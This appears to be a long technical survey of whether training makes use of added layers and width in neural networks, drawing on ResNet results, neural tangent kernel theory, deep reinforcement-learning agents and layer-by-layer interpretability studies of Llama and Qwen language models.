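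In networks with shortcuts, the error on CIFAR-10 fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.97% with 56 and 6.43% with 110. A plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60%. A 1,202-layer network with shortcuts got fewer than 0.1% of its training photographs wrong, but its error on new ones was 7.93%. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million weights for 50,000 photographs. Training therefore failed to make use of the extra layers in the 56-layer plain network, and it probably used some of the extra weights in the 1,202-layer network to memorise the training photographs.

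Shortcuts don't always remove the problem completely. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) compared simplified networks with and without shortcuts, training each kind from ten random starting points. Going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss about 3.5 times as large without shortcuts and 1.5 times as large with them. However, the 44-layer network without shortcuts could be trained only at a tenth of the learning rate used for the others, and the smaller steps could account for part of its higher loss.

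### When a very wide network hardly changes inside

In one theoretical limit, the refinement view is almost literally true of width. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of m nodes, and its output is the weighted sum of the nodes' values divided by √m. Suppose also that every node has the value 1 on some input, and training has to raise the output there by 1. If all the outgoing weights change equally, each has to rise by only 1/√m, because the m changes add up to √m, and dividing by √m gives 1.

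| Nodes (m) | Change in each weight if the sum is divided by √m | Change if it is divided by m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

In the middle column, the incoming weights and biases move by similarly small amounts. A node that starts with its threshold at 0.5 still has it very close to 0.5 after training. The hidden nodes therefore keep computing what their random starting weights made them compute, and training only finds a good way of combining the results. Since all the changes are small, the output is approximately

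f(x) = starting output + Σ (change in weight i) × (sensitivity of the output at x to weight i)

Because the sensitivities stay fixed, training amounts to fitting a weighted sum of fixed features. The neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′), is found by multiplying the sensitivities at x and x′ for each parameter and adding up the products. It determines how much training on one example changes the output at another. For instance, if K(x′, x′) is 4 and K(x, x′) is 2, a small training step on x′ that raises the output there by 0.1 raises the output at x by 0.05.

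Jacot et al. (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that this kernel is random at the start of training and changes during it, but that both effects vanish as the width goes to infinity. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) then proved that a wide enough ReLU network, fully trained, makes the same predictions as kernel regression, an older statistical method that uses such a fixed kernel and has no hidden layers to train. In this regime, doubling the width brings the network closer to a predictor that doesn't depend on width, so the added nodes only reduce random variation.

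Unlike adding nodes, adding layers changes the predictor that a network approaches in the infinite-width limit. The limiting kernel doesn't depend on the training data, as *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) explains, but it does depend on the number of layers and on the non-linear rule.

Researchers call training in this limit "lazy". *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists several conditions for it: scaling factors like the √m above, an infinitely small learning rate, unlimited training time and weights that stay near their starting values. Width alone is not enough, because when the sum is divided by m instead of √m, as in the last column of the table, each weight has to change by 1 however wide the network is. The hidden nodes can then learn new features even in an infinitely wide network, though the learning rate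 has to grow with the width or training would take too long. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the outcome depends on the relationship between the starting scale of the weights, the learning rate and the width.

Adding layers can also move a network away from the infinite-width limit. According to *Finite Depth and Width Corrections*, the variation of a ReLU network's kernel at the start of training grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. The fixed-kernel description may be good for a network with 10 layers of 1,000 nodes, where the ratio is 0.01, but it is much less reliable for one with 100 layers of 100 nodes, where the ratio is 1.

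When a network's starting features suit the task badly, a network that adapts them during training can need far fewer examples. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticizes the lazy limit because nothing that happens inside the network during training affects the result. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which Yang and Hu trained word vectors on text and tested them on analogies between words. The vectors from the infinitely wide lazy network were useless for this task. The same paper argues that "lazy" is partly a misnomer, because a huge number of tiny changes can add up to a change in features if a feature is defined as something spread over many nodes. It doesn't dispute that each node barely changes.

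To check whether a real network makes use of added nodes, one can train it at several widths and compare the hidden nodes' values on the same inputs before and after training. If the typical change halves each time the width quadruples, the network is close to the lazy regime, and further widening will mostly reduce noise. If the change stays about the same, the nodes are learning features, and the kernel argument gives no reason to think widening adds only precision.

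### Storing more features and facts

Language models do learn features, and they seem to store more of them than they have room for. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues published in 2022, showed how this can work in small networks. Suppose a layer has two numbers in which to store three features. It can give them three directions at equal angles:

| Feature | Direction |
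|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The network recovers a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector and the feature's direction, then applying ReLU. If only A is present, the stored vector is (1, 0) and the dot products are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so all three results are correct. If A and B are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the results for A and B are each 0.5 instead of 1. Storing features in overlapping directions, called superposition, works well as long as few of them occur together. With a third number, the three directions could be perpendicular and the features wouldn't interfere.

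Directions overlap less in a wider layer. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.044 in a space of 512 dimensions (one divided by the square root of 512) and by about 0.022 in 2,048 dimensions. The squared overlap, which contributes to squared error, falls in inverse proportion to the width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, by Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), found that the loss of several families of open language models also falls roughly in inverse proportion to their width. That fits the refinement view, in which the narrower network already represents every feature and added width reduces the overlap between them. But a network can also leave out a rare feature, as when the two-number layer gives A and B a direction each and has none left for C. Huang and colleagues' finding that small models lose rare tasks is closer to this second case, where added width lets the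 network represent a feature it had left out.

Facts are easier to count than features. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on invented biographies and measured how much of the information they could recall. After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, models with a wide range of depths and widths stored about 2 bits per weight, as the looped models in the previous section did. Extra weights therefore make room for new facts, not for more precise versions of old ones. After only 100 exposures, the models stored about 1 bit per weight, leaving about half of their capacity unused because the training data had not repeated the facts often enough.

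### Depth and width with the number of weights held fixed

Comparing a deep model with a wide one is informative only if they have similar numbers of weights. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12·d² weights, so a model with half the width can have four times as many layers for the same total.

In 2023, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues studied how depth affects compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar words and structures. They trained language models with 41, 134 and 374 million weights, and at each size they made the models with more layers narrower to keep the number of weights about the same. Deeper models had a lower loss and, after further training on the test tasks, generalised better. But the gains shrank quickly as layers were added, and each layer makes a model slower, so the researchers recommended using fewer layers than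 was usual. Their largest models are small by current standards, and the gains may level off at a different point in larger ones.

Depth had a larger effect in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1*, by Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024). They generated school-style math problems in which some quantities depend on others and some are irrelevant, and trained models from scratch to write out the solutions. A model with 16 layers and a width of 576 solved longer problems than one with 4 layers and a width of 1,920. By the rule above, the deep model's layers had only 64 million weights, compared with 177 million in the shallow model's layers.

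Although the models wrote out their steps, and written steps can replace layers, a model must first work out within its layers which quantities the answer depends on. Tests of the models' internal vectors were consistent with this explanation, since quantities further from the question became readable only in later layers. The two results are compatible because these problems were designed to need long chains of dependencies, which are less common in the ordinary language that the models of Petty and colleagues mostly processed.

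### Robots with up to 1,024 layers

The most dramatic gains from depth have come in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions. Networks in this field usually have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 4 to 64 layers, and up to 1,024 on one task, to control simulated robots. The robots had to learn to reach goals, such as a place in a maze, without demonstrations.

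One part of the system, the critic, turns the current situation and action into one vector and a goal into another. Training moves the two vectors closer together if the robot later reached that goal, and farther apart if the goal comes from a different attempt. A second part, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic places close to the goal. The score is the number of time steps out of 1,000 that the robot spends near its goal.

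| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushing a cube, easy version | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged "ant", hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |

Scores often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily. The jump came at 8 layers for the ant in the big maze and at 64 for the humanoid in the U-shaped maze. Depth also changed how the humanoid moved. With 4 layers, it fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, it collapsed at the wall with 64 layers and vaulted over the wall with 256.

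Wang and colleagues also compared the critics in a maze where the ant first has to move away from its goal. The 4-layer critic seemed to rate places by their straight-line distance from the goal, regardless of the wall in between. The 64-layer critic rated places along the route around the wall highly. In another test, they trained only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then set goals up to 6 units away. With 4 layers the ant reached only the nearest of these goals. With 64 it sometimes reached the farthest, apparently because the deeper networks had joined short routes into a longer one.

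Adding width helped less than adding depth. For the humanoid, widening the 4-layer networks from 256 to 2,048 nodes per layer gave a lower score than deepening them to 8 layers of 256 nodes, although the wide networks have roughly 30 times as many weights as the 8-layer ones.

If what a network computes is its input-output function, this looks like strong evidence for the new-computation view, since throwing oneself at a goal is a different behavior from walking to it, not a less precise version. But a deeper agent also trains on different data, because it explores more of its surroundings. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by having one network collect the experience while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. So the extra layers helped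 the network learn from good data but could not make up for poor data.

Several follow-up studies suggest that the depth at which a behaviour appears depends largely on the training method. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) kept nearly the same networks but trained the critic to predict when the robot would reach its goal. Their 32-layer agents clearly beat the earlier 64-layer ones on 7 of 12 tasks. On the easy cube-pushing task, their agents scored about 800 with 4 layers, while the older method needed 16 to do comparably well. A 4-layer network was evidently always able to compute a good policy for that task. The humanoid task gives stronger evidence that depth matters, because the new method began to succeed on it only at 8 layers and scored nearly 600 at 32.

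*Three Steps at a Time* (2026) found something similar when it trained the critic on sequences of three actions instead of single actions. With this change, 2 layers did about as well on the hardest ant maze as 16 had without it, and adding more layers improved results further. *ANCRe* (2026) argues, based on four of the same tasks, that standard residual networks underuse their added depth and that changing which layers the shortcuts connect makes better use of it.

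Beyond 4 layers, the usual alternatives to this training method either stopped improving or got worse. Replacing the networks' smooth non-linear rule with ReLU reduced the gains from depth, and removing normalisation did even more harm. When the agents learned from a fixed set of recorded experience instead of exploring, extra depth lowered performance sharply in two of three environments. Training the humanoid took 1.5 hours with 4 layers and 11 hours with 64, so the table compares networks given equal experience but unequal computation.

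### Proofs that training can use depth

The depth theorems for feed-forward networks in earlier sections show only that good weights exist. Two papers from 2026 prove that a training procedure can find them, at least for targets with a suitable structure.

Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, use inputs that are each 1 or −1. With eight inputs, one of their targets is a weighted sum of these products:

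- x1·x2, x3·x4, x5·x6 and x7·x8
- x1·x2·x3·x4 and x5·x6·x7·x8
- the product of all eight

Training starts without information about which inputs belong together. But if the inputs are random, a product of two inputs correlates with the target only when that product is one of the target's terms. The first layer can therefore test every pair and keep those that correlate. The second layer multiplies the kept pairs together and tests the results, and later layers repeat the process. With 1,024 inputs, there are about 45 billion products of four inputs, but after the first layer has found the 512 correct pairs, the second needs to test only about 1.2 million candidates. Eleven layers are enough for the whole target, and the number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

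The method depends on the target including the smaller products. If the target were only the product of all 1,024 inputs, no product of two inputs would correlate with it, and the first layer would have nothing to keep. The network is also built to multiply features, and training goes through its layers in order, adjusting one weight at a time, whereas ordinary gradient descent changes all the weights together.

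The negative half of the result doesn't involve training. If a network has a fixed number of layers and its width grows as any fixed power of the number of inputs, its typical (root-mean-square) error can't fall below 0.25 once there are enough inputs. A network that always outputs 0 has an error of 1, so a shallow network may still get much of the target right. The proof requires smooth non-linear rules, which excludes ReLU, and it limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector. For two hidden layers and d inputs, the stretch must stay below d^(1/4096). Even a stretch by a factor of 2, which is typical of random starting weights, would need more than 2^4096 inputs, so the theorem establishes a principle but doesn't apply directly to networks of practical size.

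*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies data that resemble a very simple grammar. A random hierarchy model starts from a label and replaces it with a short sequence of s symbols, choosing at random among m rules for that label. It then replaces each of those symbols in the same way, and repeats this for L levels. The network has to recover the label from the final sequence without seeing the intermediate steps.

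Sequences that can come from the same symbol, called synonyms, have the same statistical relationship with the label. A layer can therefore learn to treat them alike, which leaves the next layer with a shorter and simpler problem. Ren, Dandi and colleagues proved that a network with L layers, trained one layer at a time by gradient descent, can learn the task from a number of examples that grows roughly as m^L. The researchers who introduced these models had conjectured that a shallow network needs a number of examples that grows as m^(s^L). With s = 2, m = 4 and L = 5, m^L is 1,024 and m^(s^L) is about 18 billion billion.

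The claim about shallow networks comes from experiments and informal arguments, and nobody has proved it. The proof for deep networks assumes that no sequence can come from two different symbols. It also assumes that the network's layout matches the grammar, with one layer for each level and the inputs already in groups of s. In practice, a network would have to learn that structure from its data, if the data had it.

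### Testing a particular network

To find out whether training used the added capacity, the comparison should change as little as possible besides the size. Depth and width need separate runs, because a model that is both deeper and wider can't show which change helped. For a transformer, four shapes are enough to start with:

| Model | Layers | Width | Weights in the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 | 1,024 | 151 million |
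| Deeper | 24 | 1,024 | 302 million |
| Wider | 12 | 1,448 | 302 million |
| Deep and narrow | 48 | 512 | 151 million |

If the deeper model beats the baseline, the cause could be the extra steps or the extra weights. Comparing the deeper model with the wider one, or the deep and narrow model with the baseline, largely removes the difference in weights. Some difference remains because a language model also has a vector for each token in its vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, these vectors contain 51 million weights at a width of 1,024 but only 26 million at 512. Published totals may include or leave out these weights, so two models can look equal in size when their layers have different numbers of weights.

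All the models should train on the same data in the same order. Computation is harder to match, because a model with twice the weights uses about twice as much computation on every token. Researchers should therefore compare the models twice, once after the same number of tokens and once after the same amount of computation, which means training the smaller models for longer. If the larger model does better only in the first comparison, its advantage may come from the extra computation. Comparing agents that collect their own data also requires a shared pool of experience, like that of Wang and colleagues.

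Each network shape also needs its own search for a good learning rate. He and colleagues found their usual starting rate slightly too high for the 110-layer network, so they began with a tenth of it, although the usual rate led to similar accuracy in the end. The rate mattered more in *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, where the 44-layer plain network did not train at the rate that suited the other networks. If every depth had used that rate, the 44-layer network would have seemed unable to learn. A comparison can also be unfair to the smaller network, if only the new, larger one is carefully tuned.

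A comparison of networks should average several training runs of each, started from different random weights. He et al. trained a 110-layer network five times and reported a best error of 6.43% and an average of 6.61%. For the 56-layer network, they reported an error of 6.97% and gave no average. The extra depth therefore reduced error by 0.54 percentage points based on the best 110-layer run, or 0.36 based on the average.

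Whether added layers appear to help can also depend on what is measured. In an early version of the survival method, the humanoid touched its goal in under 40% of attempts with 4 layers and in all of them with 32. But at every depth it lunged at the goal and fell over, so the time it spent there stayed close to zero. The touch rate alone would therefore suggest that depth solved the task, while the time alone would hide the improvement in reaching the goal.

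Finally, researchers can compare the two models' losses on both training data and new data. If the larger model has a lower loss on both, training has made some use of the added parts. If only its training loss is lower, the added weights may be memorising examples. If its training loss is higher, as in the 56-layer network, training has probably failed to find good weights. A function-preserving expansion, which enlarges the trained small model to the full size without changing its output, can confirm this. If the large model trained from scratch has a higher training loss than the expanded model has before further training, better weights exist than the ones training found.

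## Comparing a smaller and a larger language model layer by layer

A larger model can have a lower loss than a smaller one and still reach its answers by the same steps. To tell whether the steps differ, researchers have to examine what the layers do after training. In the most direct study, Csordás and colleagues asked whether a deeper language model combines intermediate results into computations that a shallow model has too few layers to perform, or spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

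Most of their tests used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, and ten randomly chosen school mathematics problems. They repeated the main tests on other Llama models and on Qwen 3, and used two Qwen 2.5 models to compare a small network with a large one. They concentrated on mathematics because earlier work had found that it suffers most when researchers skip or swap layers. The two views of added layers predict different results:

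| Test | If added layers mainly refine | If added layers compute new things |
|---|---|---|
| Measure what each layer adds | Later layers make small changes that strengthen what is already there | Later layers keep adding a lot in new directions |
| Skip a layer | Later layers do almost the same thing without it | Later layers change, because they needed its result |
| Read out a prediction early | The answer appears partway up and then sharpens | The answer appears only after the last steps |
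| Erase one token's vector | Inputs to every step stop mattering at about the same layer | Inputs to later steps matter until later layers |
| Map a small model onto a large one | Each layer of the large model resembles one in the small model | Some layers of the large model resemble none |

### The size and direction of each layer's contribution

Every layer adds a vector to the residual stream. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), which has length 5, and a layer adds a vector of length 1. The relative size of the contribution is 0.2, and its direction determines what it does. Cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, measures this:

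| The layer adds | Cosine similarity with the stream | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | Strengthens what is there |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | Adds something in a new direction |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | −1 | Erases part of what is there |

In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative size of the contributions dropped sharply around the middle of the network, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. The contributions also changed direction around the middle. After a short early phase of strengthening what was already there, the layers in the first half mostly erased it, and from the middle onwards they strengthened it again.

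The second half therefore looks like refinement, but these measurements are crude. A layer that adds (−1.4, −0.2), the sum of the last two vectors in the table, both erases and writes something new, but its cosine similarity of −0.71 reflects only the erasing. Part of the drop in size may also come from the stream growing as layers add to it.

### Skipping a layer

For a more informative test, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt once normally and once with a single layer skipped. For each later layer, they divided the size of the change in its contribution by the size of its original contribution. If a later layer normally adds (1, 0) but adds (0.6, 0) when the earlier layer is skipped, the result is 0.4. They kept the largest value across all positions and prompts so that they wouldn't miss a layer needed for only a few tokens.

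Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, but altered the model's output probabilities about as much. So the later layers matter for the prediction but mostly don't build on one another's results. Layers that work independently act rather like parts of one wide layer, and don't provide the long sequences of dependent steps that make depth valuable in theory.

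In another version of the test, they skipped the layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after that position. Attention can carry a result forward to later tokens, so a layer that computes something reusable should affect them. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few near the top.

Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its early layers seemed to work independently of one another, and it combined information from earlier positions only from around layer 40. After that point, all the previous computation seemed to matter. Csordás and colleagues write that this model, unlike the others, uses all its layers.

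### Reading out predictions early

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies a model's final output weights to the stream after an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. Suppose, ignoring normalisation, that the output weights score the word "the" by the stream's first entry and "Austin" by its second. If the stream is (2, 1) after layer 40, the lens gives "the" a probability of 73% and "Austin" 27%. If the stream is (2, 4) after layer 60, the probabilities are 12% and 88%.

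Csordás and colleagues compared these early predictions with the final ones using the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the overlap between their five most likely tokens. By both measures, the early predictions began to approach the final ones at about the layer where the other tests had shown a change. They concluded that the second half of the network mostly refines the probabilities for the next token.

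However, a model can choose its answer by refining the probabilities. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, examined how four models' predictions changed from layer to layer on multiple-choice questions. In roughly the first half of the layers, the valid options (A, B, C and D) rose to the top of the ranking. The remaining layers determined which of them the model gave. Suppose A leads C by 30% to 28% halfway through the layers, and C leads A by 31% to 27% at the end. This small change in the probabilities switches the model's answer from A to C, which may correct a mistake.

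Gupta and colleagues also checked this without a lens. They took the vector at the answer position while the model classified a text as positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. When they did this in the early layers, the model still answered with a letter, but when they did it past the transition, it answered "positive" or "negative". This confirms that the kind of answer is fixed by then, although the specific letter may not be.

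The logit lens can mislead because a layer may store information in directions that the final output weights don't pick up. If layer 40 stored "Austin" in a third entry that those weights ignore, and a later layer moved it to the second, the lens would miss the word until the move. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer to make its prediction match the final one. But the correction may perform some of the computation that the later layers do. The plain lens measures how close the stream is to an answer that the output weights can use, while the tuned lens measures how well a simple transformation can predict that answer. The plain lens can therefore show the answer at a later layer than the tuned lens does without either being wrong.

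### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model solves a problem one step at a time, the inputs to the later steps should stay useful until later layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues erased individual positions by replacing the vector at one position after a given layer with that layer's average vector over many examples. If erasing a number after layer 10 ruins the answer but erasing it after layer 50 doesn't, the model no longer needs anything from that position after layer 50.

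In arithmetic problems, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the model, and the numbers in later steps didn't matter for any longer than the others. The result was less clear for questions that link two facts. Even in arithmetic, the test only shows when a position stops mattering. The calculation may continue after that, because attention may have moved the number to another position.

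They also calculated a depth score, an average of the layer numbers weighted by each layer's effect e on later tokens:

d = (1·e1 + 2·e2 + … + L·eL) ÷ (e1 + e2 + … + eL)

The score d is 1.2 for three layers whose effects are 4, 1 and 0, and 2.2 if the effects are 1, 2 and 2. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of linked facts needed to answer questions in MQuAKE, which require up to four.

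This is good evidence against a large shift towards later layers, but a small shift could easily go undetected. Each level of difficulty had only 20 examples. Two extra facts might need only two extra layers out of 80, which would hardly change the average. The score also counts only effects on later tokens, so it leaves out any step that affects only the token the model is about to produce.

### Mapping a small model onto a large one

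The tests so far each used one model. To compare two models directly, Csordás and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map, a matrix that predicts the large model's vector from the small model's vector for the same token. This required 1,344 maps and 80 days of GPU time. They measured the error as the length of the difference between the predicted and actual vectors, divided by the length of the actual vector. For example, predicting (3, 3) when the actual vector is (3, 4) gives an error of 0.2.

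Layers at the same relative position in the two models matched best, so layer 14 of the small model would pair with layer 24 of the large one. The best matches form a diagonal on a chart with one model's layers along each side. Csordás and colleagues therefore describe the large model as a stretched-out version of the small one.

But we should expect some diagonal pattern on either view. Both models start from the current token and end by predicting the next one, so their first layers should resemble each other, and so should their last. The diagonal shows which layers match best, but not whether the large model also does something in those layers that the small one doesn't.

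The average error can be low even if the large model computes something the small model does not. Suppose the small model stores two yes-or-no facts separately, and the large model also stores their exclusive-or. No linear map can compute exclusive-or, so the prediction would lack this result. The large model's vectors have 5,120 entries. If all of them were about the same size and the map got only that one completely wrong, the error would be 1/√5,120, or about 1.4%, even though an ability could depend on that entry.

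The two models also differ in width. The small model's vectors have 1,536 entries, so a linear map from them can produce variation in at most 1,536 independent directions and cannot capture what the large model stores in the others. The test covers only one pair of models, which Csordás and colleagues list as a limitation.

Even if the large model were a stretched-out version of the small one, it could still give different answers. For example, repeatedly replacing x with the average of x and 2/x approximates the square root of 2. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142, and further steps add only precision. But when a question asks where a chain of three look-ups leads, stopping after two gives a wrong answer rather than an approximate one. Extra steps of the same kind can therefore refine a result or compute a new one.

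The paper also reports that among 132 openly available models on a public leaderboard, deeper ones scored higher even after a statistical adjustment for width. The models differed in many other ways, so this can't show that depth caused the higher scores, but it is some evidence against the view that the second half of the layers is useless.

### Effective depth in Qwen 2.5

Hu and colleagues repeated many of these tests on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They found the same change of behaviour and tried to put a number on it, which they call effective depth. They defined it in three ways:

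- **Direction:** the layer where contributions switch from erasing to strengthening.
- **Distance:** the layer where the KL divergence between the early and final predictions falls below half its highest value.
- **Overlap:** the layer where the overlap between the five most likely tokens in the early and final predictions first exceeds 0.3.

The versions trained to follow instructions gave these results on school mathematics problems. The share of all layers is in brackets, and layer numbers start at 0.

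| Weights | Layers | Direction | Distance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 22 (0.82) | 23 (0.86) |
| 7 billion | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 25 (0.93) | 26 (0.96) |
| 14 billion | 48 | 32 (0.69) | 41 (0.88) | 45 (0.96) |
| 32 billion | 64 | 46 (0.73) | 58 (0.92) | 60 (0.95) |

Effective depth by the direction measure more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest, but stays at about three quarters of the layers. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models repeat the same pattern over more layers and don't use the added layers for new kinds of computation.

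The constant share doesn't establish that. The limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass depend on the number of layers, not on the share that come before some transition. A model that starts refining at layer 46 has had 26 more layers for earlier computation than one that starts at layer 20. The larger model could use them for longer calculations or for smaller steps, and its effective depth would be the same either way.

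The three measures also give different answers for how many layers are left for refinement. The direction measure leaves about a quarter or more. The overlap measure leaves almost none in the 14-billion-weight model, whose early predictions don't begin to resemble its final ones until the 46th of its 48 layers. The measures can also be unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For a 1.5-billion-weight model trained to reason at length, the distance measure gave layer 1 on school mathematics but layers 20 and 24 on two other kinds of question.

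They found no general increase in effective depth on harder tasks. In the 14-billion-weight model, the direction measure gave layer 27 for everyday common sense, 32 for school mathematics and 30 for high-school contest problems. None of the four models in the table had a higher value for the contest problems than for school mathematics. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning didn't have a greater effective depth either, which fits the idea that they gain extra steps by writing them out, not by using their layers differently.

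Their summary that width adds capabilities and depth adds precision claims more than these results show. Comparing the two smallest models does separate the effects of width and depth, but the tests measured what happened inside the models, not which tasks each could do.

No two of the models differ only in depth. The 14- and 32-billion-weight models come closest because their residual streams are equally wide, but the larger one has twice as many nodes in each feed-forward network as well as more layers.

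### Finding intermediate steps

Averages over all layers can't show whether a model uses a particular intermediate result. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked for such results in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. They approximated its feed-forward networks with 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, and traced how these features influenced one another. They then tested their explanations by changing features in the original model.

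For example, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The tracing suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model used the state as an intermediate step, although a more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed.

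In another example, the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The researchers found features for planned words like these in about half of the poems they investigated. When they added features for a different word in 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time.

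A third example is the calculation (4 + 5) × 3. The features for 4 + 5 normally push the model towards outputting "9". Here, other features detected that another step remained, and the model used the 9 to reach 27. Csordás and colleagues wrote that they knew of no evidence for a mechanism that sometimes produces the output directly and sometimes passes its result to another mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues seem to have found one, though they describe the evidence from this case as only suggestive.

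These examples are consistent with the results from skipping layers. "Texas" and the planned rhyme could both appear in the first half of the model, where Csordás and colleagues found that layers build on one another. The examples show that a language model can compute and reuse an intermediate result in a single pass, but not how often this happens. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successful cases.

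Most of the examples also provide no evidence about the effect of size. In one exception, Lindsey and colleagues measured how many of the same features were active for a passage and its translation. They found more sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and the increase was especially large between languages with different scripts. This is a difference in internal procedure, but it may not be due to size alone, because the two models may also have differed in their training.

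### How often models combine facts internally

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often models combine facts without writing down the steps. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, they tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on 45,595 prompts. One prompt is about the mother of the singer of "Superstition", so the model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother.

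In about 70% of cases, mentioning the song made "Stevie Wonder" easier to read from the model's internal vectors. In about 60%, changing the vectors to make the name easier to read made the output agree better with the model's stored information about his mother. Both happened in about 40% of cases. That is above the chance baseline of 25%, but two unrelated events with probabilities of 70% and 60% would coincide 42% of the time, so the average doesn't show that the steps are connected. The evidence was much stronger for some kinds of question, where both happened in more than 80% of cases.

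The first step became more frequent as the models grew, but the second step and the combination of both stayed about as frequent as before. In these models, added size improved recall of the linking fact more than its use. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026) describes later studies that found a similar problem, in which models often retrieve the linking fact correctly but don't use it in their higher layers.

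Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, sorted questions from MQuAKE by whether the model could answer each part separately. Their counts show how often two models answered the full question correctly when they knew every fact in it:

| Model | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 44% | 27% | 19% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 59% | 41% | 41% |

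The models are similar in size, so the large difference between them probably comes mostly from their training. Researchers who compared a small model from one developer with a large one from another could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of size.

Liu and colleagues also found that the steps don't always appear in order. For questions with four linked facts, the final answer became readable in Llama 3 at layer 4.2 on average, at the last position of the question. The first linking fact became readable only at layer 5.6, at the position of the question's subject. They found no reversal for questions with two facts. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. The reversal counts against the model recalling facts strictly one after another, but a readable answer is not necessarily one the model has selected.

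A model can also answer these questions correctly from memory, without using the link, if it saw the first and last items together in its training data. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out the steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. So models can sometimes combine facts internally, but knowing both facts isn't enough. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, nonetheless concludes that different layers perform different parts of multi-step tasks.

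### Training that makes models use more depth

Evidence from Csordás and colleagues suggests that the fixed use of depth comes partly from how language models are trained. The researchers trained transformers with 244 million weights from scratch on mathematics. Unlike most of the large models, these used more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger when the models didn't have to predict the text of the question. Questions are hard to predict, and the researchers suggest that trying to predict them takes up layers that could otherwise help with the answer.

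They also tried a kind of looped transformer, which used its depth even more fully. On calculations longer than those in training, its accuracy was 36% when it had learned to predict the questions and 63% when it hadn't. For the ordinary transformer, the figures were 41% and 48%. But the researchers judged the use of depth by inspecting only four examples by hand. Further training on the same mathematics changed an existing Llama model with 3 billion weights only slightly.

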